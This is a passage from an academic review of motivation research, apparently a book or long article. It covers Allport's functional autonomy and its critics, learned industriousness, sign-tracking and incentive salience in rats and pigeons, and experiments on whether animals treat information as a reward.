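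Allport's last everyday example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law. She comes to love it, and stands by it even when it grows up to be a criminal and a burden to her. Her devotion is plainly a motive, and it no longer serves her original purposes. But caring for a baby involves a great deal of close contact, which can be rewarding in itself. Her first motives may only have kept her near the child until a different motive could form.

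### Rats, ears and detours

Allport also cited animal experiments. In one, Willard Olson coated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, and the rats tried to rub and clean it off. He applied more collodion four days later. From then on, these rats made more cleaning movements than control rats. A month after the experiment began, they were still making a great many, although Olson found no trace of irritation under a microscope.

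This is at best evidence of a habit. Removing the film had probably brought relief, which would have reinforced the movements, and rats groom themselves often enough to maintain the habit. Repeated scratching may also have kept the ears itching, even if a microscope showed no damage to the skin. Allport acknowledged that the experiment did not establish whether the habit was permanent. It also did not establish that the rats wanted to scratch. An experimenter could have kept the rats from reaching their ears with their paws to see whether they rubbed their ears against something instead, but this might only have shown that their ears itched.

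Another experiment, by H. C. Gilhousen, used rats that had learned a long and difficult route to a goal. When he offered them a short, easy route, they kept taking the long one for a time, even after they had learned the alternative. The long route still took them to the goal, so their original motive had not disappeared. They were temporarily following a habit, using an inefficient means to an old end.

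Allport's third example was that rats that had learned a task when hungry often still performed it when full. Habit could explain this, but so could the original motive, as it did with Balleine's full rats.

Allport even included a mollusc that burrows in the sand in time with the tides and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory. An internal clock could produce this without any motive. Allport used the idea of autonomy so broadly that some of his evidence has little to do with wanting.

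### Skills that become interests

Allport's account of skill is more persuasive. A student may take a course because it is compulsory, because it pleases his parents, or because it meets at a convenient time, and end up absorbed in the subject for life. Slow extinction is an unlikely explanation, because the original rewards could have stopped decades ago. Habit does not fit well either, because he seeks out new problems.

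The measurements Allport cited are less informative. He noted that people tend to like what they are good at, but people also practise what they like, so the correlation does not show that skill produces interest. He also noted that factory workers who had sped up to earn special incentives kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended. They may have got used to the pace, found a quicker method, or worried about what the foreman would think if they slowed down.

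Even the student may have been responding to a reward he already enjoyed. Rats will learn to press a bar apparently just to explore, and people seem to enjoy finding things out. If the student already did, the compulsory course gave him something new to find out about. His interest would be genuine and lasting, but it would not have grown out of the wish to please his parents.

### McDougall's objection

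McDougall asked why, if mechanisms can turn into drives, the most practised ones don't become the strongest drives. Adults have practised walking, talking and getting dressed more than almost anything else, but they usually walk to get somewhere. In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), he called motor habits "mere inert machinery" that needs an impulse from the instincts to set it going.

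McDougall explained adult interests as "sentiments", each formed when several instincts combine around a person, object or idea. A parent's love for a child, for example, might combine tenderness with pride. In the chapter on his "hormic", or purposive, psychology in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he held that these combinations direct inborn impulses to new goals and give rise to new desires. He and Allport therefore agreed that people come to want new things, but disagreed about whether an inborn impulse still supplies the energy. That is very hard to test because nobody can remove an instinct to see whether the interest survives without it.

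Allport accepted that the objection held against the slogan that mechanisms may become drives, but replied that only unfinished skills have driving force. A child learning to walk walks for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to drive. Once the skill is automatic, people use it only for some other purpose. People keep pursuing art, science and love because nobody ever finishes them.

This corrected Woodworth less than Allport suggested. Woodworth had already written that a mechanism is a drive when it is effective but not yet fully automatic, and that people are interested in difficulties they can overcome.

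The reply explains why a new driver might go out just to drive and an experienced one would not. Psychologists could also test its prediction that interest in a skill should fall as the skill nears perfection. But the reply is hard to reconcile with much of Allport's other evidence. Scratching an ear and running a familiar route are about as automatic as behaviour gets, so by his own rule they should have no driving force. The same should be true of the good workman's craft, which he may have perfected years ago.

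Walking leaves room for improvement just as a craft does, as race walking shows, so Allport could not use that to explain why a craft holds people's interest and walking doesn't. Unless there is a way to tell beforehand which skills count as unfinished, the rule can fit any result, because a skill can be called finished whenever people lose interest in it and unfinished whenever they don't. Being unfinished is also not enough to sustain a motive, since many people learn to play the piano badly and then feel no urge to continue.

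Allport supported his reply with experiments from the 1920s on interrupted tasks. Bluma Zeigarnik had reported that people remember such tasks better than completed ones, and Maria Ovsiankina that people tend to resume them. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier found a general tendency to resume unfinished tasks, but no general advantage in memory for them. This supports the more relevant part of Allport's argument, since returning to a task is better evidence of a motive than remembering it. But wanting to finish a puzzle for a few minutes after an interruption is very different from loving science for forty years.

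### Two kinds of autonomy

In 1961 Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds. Perseverative autonomy covers routines, addictions and other behaviour that keeps itself going once started. Propriate autonomy, named after "proprium", Allport's term for the self, covers the interests and values that people regard as central to who they are. Höger (2012), in *Gordon W. Allport*, illustrates perseverative autonomy with tooth-brushing, which children begin out of obedience and later feel a need to do. His example of propriate autonomy, taken from Allport, is a son who reluctantly takes over his father's firm and gradually makes it a large part of his life.

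Under this division, Olson's rats could show at most perseverative autonomy, and habit explains most such cases without a new motive. An outline from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill defines perseverative autonomy as the tendency of basic behaviours, such as addictive ones, to continue without reinforcement. Addiction is an odd example, because a drug goes on affecting its user and relief from withdrawal can reinforce taking it.

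Allport had almost no experimental evidence for the more interesting claim, which is about propriate autonomy. In 1937 he had used neuroses as evidence for functional autonomy, but by 1961 he had narrowed the principle to exclude some of them, along with biological drives and habits that merely serve other motives. He admitted that there was no simple test for whether a motive was autonomous, and that motives might be autonomous to different degrees.

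Peter Bertocci asked in 1940 why some old mechanisms do not become self-sufficient drives. Allport answered that a motive can be independent of its origins but never of the self. This answer makes the theory more believable, but with it Allport conceded that something outside the motive helps to sustain it, and the answer does not explain how the self picks out some activities and not others. When Allport later tried to explain why functional autonomy happens, he appealed to the purposive nature of human beings, which comes close to saying that people acquire new purposes because it is in their nature to do so.

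David McClelland argued in 1942 that functional autonomy was an extinction phenomenon, in which motives that seem to have become independent are just fading slowly. Zimmerman's rats show how slow fading can be when rewards have been irregular, as they usually are in ordinary life. Slow fading does not explain a motive that grows, but Allport's evidence for growth came from anecdotes. John Seward, who had put rats in an empty food box, was still looking for a mechanism behind the principle in 1963. Allport's principle describes motives that persist, but it does not explain why they persist or why others fade. Höger notes that personality psychologists have not really taken up the theory, and that its language of energies and tensions is out of date.

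### Learning to like effort

In 1992 Robert Eisenberger proposed a mechanism, which he called learned industriousness, that could produce something like Allport's good workman. Hard work usually feels unpleasant, but if rewards regularly follow it, the feeling of effort should become a conditioned reinforcer, as a click does when food follows it, and so become less unpleasant. Because effort feels much the same in many tasks, people should also become more willing to work hard at tasks they have never been rewarded for.

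In an earlier experiment, Eisenberger and a colleague gave some students hard problems and others easy ones. Those given hard problems later persisted longer with anagrams and cheated less. This shows that effort in one task can carry over to another, but the students may have learned only that persistence leads to success in that laboratory.

Georgia Clay, Veronika Job and colleagues tested the idea more directly in six experiments published in 2022. In the first, 121 people did a memory task. One group's rewards depended on their effort, which the experimenters estimated from cardiovascular measurements, while the other group's rewards did not. Everyone then chose how hard their problems would be in an arithmetic task, knowing they would get no further reward for their performance. The people rewarded for effort chose harder problems. Taken together, the other five experiments, run online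 with 1,457 people in total, supported the same conclusion.

These experiments are much better evidence than an anecdote about a workman. The arithmetic was a different task, so a habit of responding in the memory task cannot explain the choices, and the participants had no reason to expect more money. They may still have inferred that the experimenters admired effort and chosen so as to please them. The experiments also tested people soon after the rewards stopped, whereas Allport was interested in motives that last decades. If effort is a conditioned reinforcer, it should lose its appeal if it goes unrewarded for long enough.

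The effect also seems fragile. In 2024 Hause Lin, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues rewarded people for choosing harder tasks and then withdrew the rewards. They found only limited evidence that people kept choosing harder versions of the same task, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to an unrelated task.

### Means that fuse with ends

In 2018, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues offered a different explanation, proposing that an activity becomes intrinsically motivating, meaning that people do it for its own sake, to the degree that they experience it and its goal as one thing. The two are more likely to fuse if they often occur together, resemble each other, and come close together in time. Fusion is also more likely if the activity serves no other goal and no other activity serves that goal. Someone who relaxes only by taking walks may stop thinking of walking as a way to relax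 and just enjoy the walk.

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, who worked with Kruglanski on the theory, tested the role of timing in experiments also published in 2018. People who received an immediate bonus were more likely to continue the activity after the bonus ended than people who received a delayed one. If they had been working only for the bonus, both groups should have been equally likely to stop. Conditioned reinforcement could also explain the result, because a shorter delay should make an activity a stronger conditioned reinforcer.

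Fusion is almost the opposite of what Allport described. For Allport, the tie between the old goal and the activity breaks, while for Kruglanski it becomes so close that people no longer notice that the two are separate. The difference matters if the goal loses its value. A walk that has fused with relaxation should become less attractive to someone who no longer wants to relax, but a love of walking that is independent of its origin should survive. Experiments in which people continue an activity after a bonus ends do not show which account is right, because the participants still value money.

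### When rewards reduce interest

Promising people a reward for an activity can reduce their interest in it. If useful activities readily came to be wanted for themselves, the reward should often increase that interest instead. In a well-known 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children in the other two groups.

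A surprise certificate did not reduce children's interest in drawing, so the certificate alone could not explain the effect. Lepper and colleagues suggested that the children who expected a certificate had enjoyed drawing for itself but came to see it, at least for a while, as a means of getting the certificate.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that expected, tangible rewards generally reduce later interest in a task, whereas praise tends to increase it. Eisenberger and Judy Cameron had argued in 1996 that the harm occurs only under limited conditions that are easy to avoid, such as rewarding people regardless of how well they do. The two sides analyzed much the same experiments but disagreed partly because they grouped the rewards and tasks differently.

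These findings are compatible with learned industriousness. The children in Lepper's study got certificates for taking part, whereas Clay's participants earned rewards for trying hard. A reward's effect also depends on whether it seems to belong to the activity. In 1975 Kruglanski and colleagues found that payment increased interest in a coin-tossing game, in which money is normally at stake, but reduced interest in building models.

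Unlike Lepper's children, Allport's student had no interest to lose at the start. In 2001 Cameron and colleagues reviewed the experiments again and concluded that rewards tend to increase later interest in tasks that people find dull. The same prize could therefore help a bored student become interested in a subject but make a keen student less interested in it.

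## Sign-tracking: when the cue for a reward becomes wanted

Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. One of their failures was a raccoon that behaved rather like Allport's miser. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how they tried to train it to put coins into a piggy bank. They first fed it for picking up a coin, then only for dropping the coin into a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing never earned any food, but it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

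Their pigs had a similar problem. A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. It did this quickly at first, but after some weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually the pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and could not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

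The animals were treating the coins like food, though they might seem to have come to value them for themselves. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands' chickens were supposed to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, much as a chicken breaks open a seed pod.

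The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" and considered it a clear failure of conditioning theory. Later researchers explained it as a conflict between two kinds of conditioning. Instrumental conditioning taught the pig to deliver the coin. But the coin also regularly came before food, so the pig began to respond to it as it would to food, through Pavlovian conditioning. This would also explain why hunger did not help, since a hungrier pig should be more strongly drawn to anything associated with food. But the Brelands had no control groups, so better evidence had to come from the laboratory.

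### Pecking that costs food

In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins were looking for an easier way to teach pigeons to peck a key. They lit the key for a few seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, whether or not it had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 birds pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called the procedure autoshaping, because the birds in effect trained themselves.

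Accidental reinforcement by the grain may explain the later pecks, but it cannot explain a bird's first peck, because no peck had yet been reinforced. Birds did not reliably start pecking when the light came after the grain, or when the two came at unrelated times, so the pecking depended on the light signalling food.

In 1969, David and Harriet Williams removed the possibility of accidental reinforcement. They lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten birds trained this way from the start still began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had earlier earned grain by pecking, kept pecking for over 1,000 trials under the new rule. Researchers call this negative automaintenance.

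Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, on which pecks cancelled food, with a white key, on which pecks made no difference. They matched how often food followed each colour. The pigeons were sensitive to the effect of their pecks, even though it did not stop them pecking the red key. When the Williamses provided a second key on which pecks did not cancel food, birds that could not stop pecking switched to that one.

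A later experiment by Federico Sanabria and colleagues found much less of this pecking that lost the birds food, perhaps partly because their key stayed lit for a fixed time even if the bird pecked it. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the two laboratories may also have had different kinds of pigeon. In their computer model, one system works out the consequences of each action and so learns to leave the key alone. Another attaches value to objects that come before food, regardless of what happens if the bird pecks them. The model adds the outputs of the two systems, and simulated pigeons that give more weight to the second keep pecking. The model reproduced the general pattern of both experiments, but Lesaint and colleagues chose its settings by hand to make it do so.

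These experiments do not show that the light keeps its power after it stops signalling food, because a bird that pecks on 60% of trials still gets grain after the light on the other 40%. If it pecked on every trial, the light would never be followed by grain, and the bird's pecking should eventually weaken. It would then get grain on the trials when it didn't peck, and be drawn to the light again. It is also doubtful that the light was the birds' goal, because every peck in the Williamses' experiment turned it off.

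Rats do something similar with levers. In the 1970s, Gail Peterson and colleagues pushed a lit lever into a rat's cage for 15 seconds and gave it food when the lever withdrew. A lever on the other side came and went without food. The rats licked and gnawed the lever that signalled food, although touching it had no effect. When the lever signalled rewarding brain stimulation instead, rats mostly sniffed and pawed it. They responded less once the experimenters stopped the rewards.

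Sign-tracking is approaching and handling the cue, while goal-tracking is going to the place where the reward will arrive. The kind of cue affects which one occurs. Rats approached a light that signalled food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound.

### Predicting, liking and wanting

A rat can learn from a lever that food is coming without being attracted to the lever, just as passengers can read a departure board without wanting to touch it. In both cases, the cue lacks what Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge called incentive salience, the power of a reward cue to attract and to be wanted. They introduced the theory in 1993 to explain why drug users can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

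The idea builds on earlier work by Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it predicts. Toates added that the cue's power depends on the animal's bodily state, so a cue for food should attract a hungry animal more than a full one.

Wanting in this sense also differs from liking, which is the pleasure the reward gives. Researchers measure liking in rats partly by their facial expressions, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still showed signs of liking sugar, although they would starve unless someone fed them. Apparently they could still enjoy food but were no longer motivated to get it.

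Incentive salience affects what an animal does when it meets the cue, whereas conditioned reinforcement strengthens the action that came before the cue. A shop sign, for example, can draw in a passer-by who did nothing to make it appear.

Researchers treat conditioned reinforcement as one sign that a cue has incentive salience. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) lists three properties of such a cue: it attracts animals, they desire it, and it can spur them to act. Researchers usually measure desire with the new-response test. To test whether the cue spurs action, they present it while the animal is working for something. In an early example, William Estes played a tone when he gave rats food in a cage without a lever, then taught them to press a lever for food. When he later played the tone while the lever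 was available, they pressed more, although neither the tone nor pressing the lever brought food any longer.

A cue can have one of these properties without the others, so approaching a lever doesn't by itself show that a rat would work to make the lever appear.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Rats differ in how they respond to the same cue. In a standard procedure, a lever enters the cage for eight seconds, then withdraws, and a food pellet drops into a cup. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait. Both groups learn that the lever signals food, and both get the pellet whatever they do.

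In 2009 Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel tested whether the lever was equally rewarding to sign-trackers and goal-trackers. The rats could poke their noses into a hole, a new response that made the lever appear briefly without food. Sign-trackers poked more, which suggests that the lever was a stronger conditioned reinforcer for them. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review of cues in addiction, draws the same conclusion and infers that learning that a cue predicts a reward is not enough to make the cue motivating.

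Cues can become reinforcing for goal-trackers too. When Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, used a tone instead of a lever, all the rats went to the food cup, including those that had previously gnawed the lever. The tone was an equally good conditioned reinforcer for both groups, so a rat can work for a cue that it does not approach. Sign-trackers may differ from goal-trackers less in how much they value cues in general than in how they respond to cues they can touch.

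Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that the two groups also differed in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is important for motivation. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarizes the results. Over six training sessions, the sign-trackers released more and more dopamine when the lever appeared and less when the food arrived. In goal-trackers, both responses stayed fairly stable.

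Flagel and colleagues then gave rats flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine, before each of seven sessions. It stopped sign-trackers from approaching the lever and goal-trackers from approaching the cup. The drug might only have made the rats less active, so the researchers tested them without it in an eighth session. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reports that the sign-trackers ignored the lever, as untrained rats do. The goal-trackers went to the cup, so they had learned about the food while the drug was blocking their dopamine.

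*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, another 2026 review, argues that these results challenge the view that dopamine only signals errors in predicting reward. Both groups learned that the cue predicted food, so if that view were right, the dopamine response should have shifted from food to cue in both. But perhaps only sign-trackers learn from dopamine's error signal, and goal-trackers learn to predict the food in another way. The experiments show that predicting food and being drawn to its cue can depend on different processes, but they don't settle what the dopamine signal represents.

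The division between the groups is also less sharp than it first appeared. Dopamine acts through several types of receptor, and *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that rats needed one of them, D1, to learn either response, but needed D2 only to learn sign-tracking. The study did not exactly repeat Flagel's comparison, because its rats goal-tracked in response to a click rather than a lever. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025) found that rats with more sensitive D2 receptors tended to sign-track more, but D2 sensitivity did not predict how much they would goal-track.

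### A lever that signalled disgusting salt

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that a cue for something disgusting can suddenly become attractive. This should not happen if a cue's attraction comes only from the rewards that have followed it. The researchers inserted a lever into each rat's cage and then squirted an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth. A different lever signalled sugar water. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes retreating to the far side of the cage.

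The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which produces a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. When the salt lever next appeared, they rushed to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They had not tasted the salt again, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now pleasant.

This is hard to explain if the lever's attraction is a running total or average of past rewards. Suppose each squirt of salt was worth −1 to the rat. However many squirts it had received, their average would still be −1 when the lever next appeared. The rat would have kept away until it had tasted the salt while in its new state, and then changed its behavior gradually.

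*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published before the experiment, proposes that the brain combines what it has learned about a cue with the body's current state each time the cue appears. If the lever's learned value is −1 and salt deprivation adds 3, the lever is at once worth 2. Multiplying −1 by any positive number would leave it negative, so the state must do more than amplify the learned value. The model applies the same idea to amphetamine, which raises dopamine and can make a cue for sugar more motivating without further learning about the sugar.

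The salt-deprived rats adapted faster than Balleine's full rats, which first had to taste the food on a full stomach. The wanting that a cue triggers may therefore adjust to a new need before the animal has learned what an outcome is worth in that state. But salt could be a special case. Animals have an inborn appetite for salt when they are short of it, so the rats only had to learn which lever went with the taste. People have no inborn appetite for most of what they learn to want, including money. Even with food, a full stomach does not always cancel the cue's effect, since Weingarten's full rats ate at a signal.

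The salt experiment suggests that a cue's attraction continues to depend on the reward it signals, rather than the cue coming to be wanted for itself. The lever attracted the rats when they needed salt and repelled them when they did not, even though biting it brought no salt.

### Making the food unwanted

Devaluation tests measure whether the cue still attracts the animal once the reward has lost its value. The results conflict. In 2015 Sara Morrison and colleagues paired a lever with sugar, then, with the lever absent, made the rats ill after they ate sugar. In a later test, the rats went to the food cup less but approached the lever at least as much as before. In 2018 Rifka Derman and colleagues also used illness to devalue the reward, and found that sign-tracking fell.

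The amount of training and the method of devaluation may explain some of the disagreement. In 2020 Sara Keefer, Donna Calu and colleagues let rats fill up either on the pellets the lever had signalled or on their ordinary food. Goal-trackers responded less after filling up on the pellets, both early and late in training. Sign-trackers did so only after about 17 sessions. When the experimenters used illness to devalue the pellets instead, sign-trackers kept going to the lever even after long training.

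Keefer and colleagues suggest that sign-trackers can adjust to their present bodily state but have trouble putting separate experiences together. Being full may directly make the lever less attractive to a rat, as salt deprivation made it more attractive in the salt experiment. A rat that became ill in its home cage never experienced the lever and the illness together, so it has to link them through the pellet. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for Derman's finding that illness reduced sign-tracking.

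Another possibility is that the aversion does not always carry over to the place of the test. Kenneth Amaya and colleagues reported in 2020 that whether devaluation reduced sign-tracking depended on where the rats had learned to dislike the food. If a rat dislikes the pellets in its home cage but would still eat them in the test cage, its interest in the lever is weak evidence about whether the lever's value depends on the food.

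Sex and brain chemistry may also matter. *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* (2025) links cannabinoid receptors in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, to male rats' sensitivity to devaluation.

When sign-tracking does survive devaluation, the rat is probably not approaching the lever to get food. But it may not want the lever for its own sake either, because the sight of the lever could trigger the approach out of habit. Learning a new response to get a cue is better evidence that a rat wants the cue. Rats in an experiment by Parkinson did this for a cue to sugar water they had come to dislike, but the experiment did not separate sign-trackers from goal-trackers.

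Sign-tracking can also last longer than goal-tracking when the food stops. Allison Ahrens and colleagues found in 2016 that sign-trackers kept approaching the lever through more sessions without food than goal-trackers kept approaching the cup. The lever may have had some value of its own for the sign-trackers, or they may have been slower to learn that food no longer followed it.

### How many types of rat?

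All these comparisons depend on how researchers decide which rats are sign-trackers. Most use an index that Meyer and colleagues introduced in their 2012 analysis of 1,878 rats. It is the average of three scores, which *Individual Variation in Intrinsic Neuronal Properties* (2025) calculates as follows, for a lever that stays out for ten seconds:

- Response bias: (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)
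- Latency score: (average delay before entering the cup − average delay before pressing the lever) / 10
- Probability difference: share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a cup entry

The index runs from −1 for a rat that only visits the cup to +1 for one that only presses the lever. Suppose a rat presses 30 times and enters the cup 10 times, so its response bias is 20/40, or 0.5. It takes 3 seconds to press the lever and 6 to enter the cup, which gives a latency score of 0.3. It presses on 80% of trials and enters the cup on 40%, a difference of 0.4. Its index is the average of these three scores, 0.4. Many laboratories count only rats at 0.5 or above as sign-trackers, so they would call this one intermediate. Others set the cutoff at 0.3 and would call it a sign-tracker.

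Godin and Huppé-Gourgues (2025) show in *Behavior classification* how much this choice matters. They sorted the same 189 rats three times, once with the usual cutoffs of ±0.5 and twice with methods that set the cutoffs from the data. One method, k-means, groups rats with similar scores. The other places the cutoffs where the number of rats rises or falls most steeply as the score changes.

| Method | Sign-trackers | Intermediate | Goal-trackers |
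|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoffs of ±0.5 | 65 | 85 | 39 |
| Steepest change | 92 | 57 | 40 |
| k-means | 100 | 39 | 50 |

In a smaller group of 34 rats, the fixed cutoffs classified only two as goal-trackers, while each of the other methods classified eight that way. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues recommend setting cutoffs from the data, but their results give reason to doubt that there are distinct types. When they plotted lever presses, cup entries and delays separately, the rats did not form three clear clusters. The researchers suggest that rats may start out on a continuum and that repetitive training pushes them towards the extremes.

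A rat's place on the scale also changes with training. In the 2025 devaluation study, goal-trackers and intermediate rats shifted from the cup towards the lever over 12 sessions, so the same rat could get a different label depending on the day. The arrangement of cue and food matters too. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior* (2025) measured both responses in the same rats. Early in training, rats that got the cue before the food visited the cup more than rats that got the food first, but by the end they visited it less.

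Researchers who study people often have to separate sign-trackers from goal-trackers even more arbitrarily. *Sign- vs. goal-tracking is associated with greater adiposity and altered functional connectivity* (2025) measured whether people looked more at an image that predicted candy or at the candy and its dispenser. Its main analysis used this measure as a continuous score. For a further comparison, it used a rule that would produce two groups from any set of scores: it labelled the top two-fifths sign-trackers and the bottom two-fifths goal-trackers, and left out the nine people in the middle.

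Although these problems do not undermine the finding that some rats are more drawn to a lever than others, they make it risky to treat sign-tracking as a general tendency to want cues. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (King, Tripi and colleagues, 2021) found in a large sample of rats that an animal's response to food cues did not predict its response to cocaine cues.

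## Information as a reward: observing responses and costly choices

Someone waiting for a parcel may check its tracking page several times a day, although checking does not bring the parcel any sooner. Animals will also work to see a signal that shows whether food is coming. Dinsmoor (1983), in *Observing and conditioned reinforcement*, calls this an observing response, which gives the animal access to signals about reward but does not change the reward schedule.

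The pigeons in Shahan and Podlesnik's experiment made observing responses, which bring a signal but no extra grain. On a chain schedule, by contrast, a pigeon may peck for the next light only because it cannot earn grain without that light.

### Wyckoff's pedal

L. Benjamin Wyckoff described the method in 1952. His pigeons pecked a white key. In rich periods, pecking earned food every 30 seconds, and in poor periods it earned nothing. The periods alternated unpredictably, and the key looked the same in both. But if a pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in a rich period and green in a poor one. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal, although doing so did not change which period they were in.

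The colours had one possible use, since a pigeon that saw green could stop pecking and save energy. Later experimenters removed this use by delivering food without requiring a response after the signal, and animals still chose to see the signals.

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. The uncertainty-reduction hypothesis is that animals dislike not knowing what will happen, so information is a primary reinforcer. The good-news hypothesis is that the red key became a conditioned reinforcer because it went with food, and that the chance of seeing red kept the pigeons stepping on the pedal.

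The good-news hypothesis has to explain why green did not deter the pigeons. If rich and poor periods are equally common and a colour is worth as much as the chance of food that goes with it, red is worth 1, green 0 and white 0.5. Stepping on the pedal replaces a white key worth 0.5 with an equal chance of red or green, which is also worth 0.5 on average. The pedal is therefore attractive only if good news affects the pigeon more than bad news does.

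Dinsmoor's explanation is that animals look at good news for longer than bad news. If a pigeon watches the red key for ten seconds but steps off the pedal after two seconds of green, red takes up 83% of the time it spends looking at coloured keys, although only half the periods are rich. The coloured keys are therefore paired with more food than the white one. This explanation works less well for signals that an animal cannot avoid by looking away, such as sounds.

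### Is bad news worth having?

The two hypotheses make different predictions about a response that produces only the signal for no food. This signal removes as much uncertainty as the signal for food, so the uncertainty-reduction hypothesis predicts that animals will work for it. Several laboratories found that pigeons did not keep observing when the response produced only this bad news. Dinsmoor concluded that the signal for the worse outcome was not reinforcing. Fantino, in *Optimal and Non-optimal Behavior Across Species*, concludes that only good news maintains observing and that animals prefer no news to bad news.

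People behaved similarly in a set of experiments published in 1983. College students received points they could exchange for money, and could press levers to see signals that did not affect their earnings. They preferred signals unrelated to the points over one showing that no points were coming.

Animals will work for a signal that no food is coming if they can use it. In one experiment, pecking during poor periods reduced the food pigeons got in the next rich period. The pigeons made a response that produced only the no-food signal, which helped them avoid this loss. When pecking in poor periods did not reduce their later food, they stopped making the response.

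Ajuwon and colleagues found that rats would choose to receive bad news even when they could not use it. They gave 24 rats two levers. Pressing either one led to food half the time, after a ten-second wait. The sounds that followed the uninformative lever were unrelated to whether food was coming. The informative lever produced different sounds for food and no food in one group, a sound only when no food was coming in a second, and a sound only when food was coming in a third.

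All three groups came to prefer the informative lever. At the end of the experiment, the rats with both sounds chose it 99.8% of the time, those with only the good-news sound 98.8%, and those with only the bad-news sound 90%. The last group's preference may still fit the good-news hypothesis, even without a good-news sound, because silence had probably become a good-news signal. After the informative lever, silence always meant food for these rats, and they spent more time with their heads in the food tray during the silence than during the bad-news sound.

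Uncertainty reduction also has trouble explaining why the rats with only the bad-news sound took longer to develop their preference, since that sound gave them as much information as the good-news sound gave the others. Ajuwon and colleagues concluded that an extended version of the good-news hypothesis could explain their results, or that both processes might be involved.

Varying the probability of food gives a more precise test. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the uncertainty of an event with two outcomes as

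H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of one outcome and H is in units called bits. If food comes half the time, H is 1 bit, the most it can be. If food comes on 12.5% or 87.5% of trials, H is 0.54 bits in both cases. If animals want to reduce uncertainty, they should therefore prefer informative signals most at 50%, and equally at 12.5% and 87.5%.

Karen Roper and Thomas Zentall found in 1999 that pigeons did not follow this pattern. The birds chose the informative option 98% of the time when both options gave food on 12.5% of trials, but only 68% of the time when both gave food on 87.5% of trials. The good-news hypothesis fits better, because a signal that food is certain is a much greater improvement when food is rare. The results do not rule out some liking for information, but the amount of uncertainty removed cannot have determined the birds' preference.

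### Signals that add nothing

Information may also determine which signals become conditioned reinforcers. In 1962 David Egger and Neal Miller trained rats with two signals, such as a tone and a light. The tone came on slightly before the light, and both ended when food arrived. Both signals were paired with food equally often, but the light was redundant because the tone already predicted food. The rats later pressed a lever more for the tone than for the light.

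González, Seitz and colleagues (2021) point out other possible explanations in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*. The tone and the light started at different times before the food, which can affect how well a signal reinforces. The rats had also heard the tone alone at the start of each trial but had never seen the light alone, so the light alone was less like what they had experienced in training.

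Another comparison by Egger and Miller helps answer both objections. For other rats, they sometimes played the tone without food, which made the tone unreliable, so the light added information. The light was a better reinforcer for these rats than for those for which it was redundant, although its timing before food was the same and neither group had ever seen it alone.

González and colleagues' own experiment shows that pairing a stimulus with food can do little to make it rewarding. They gave rats a sound and a flashing light together, followed by a sugar pellet, 128 times over four days. When the rats were then given a lever, those whose presses produced the sound and light together pressed far more than those whose presses produced only the sound. The sound-only group pressed no more than rats whose presses produced an unfamiliar sound. The rats may have learned the sound and light as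 a single signal, or the light may have kept them from learning much about the sound.

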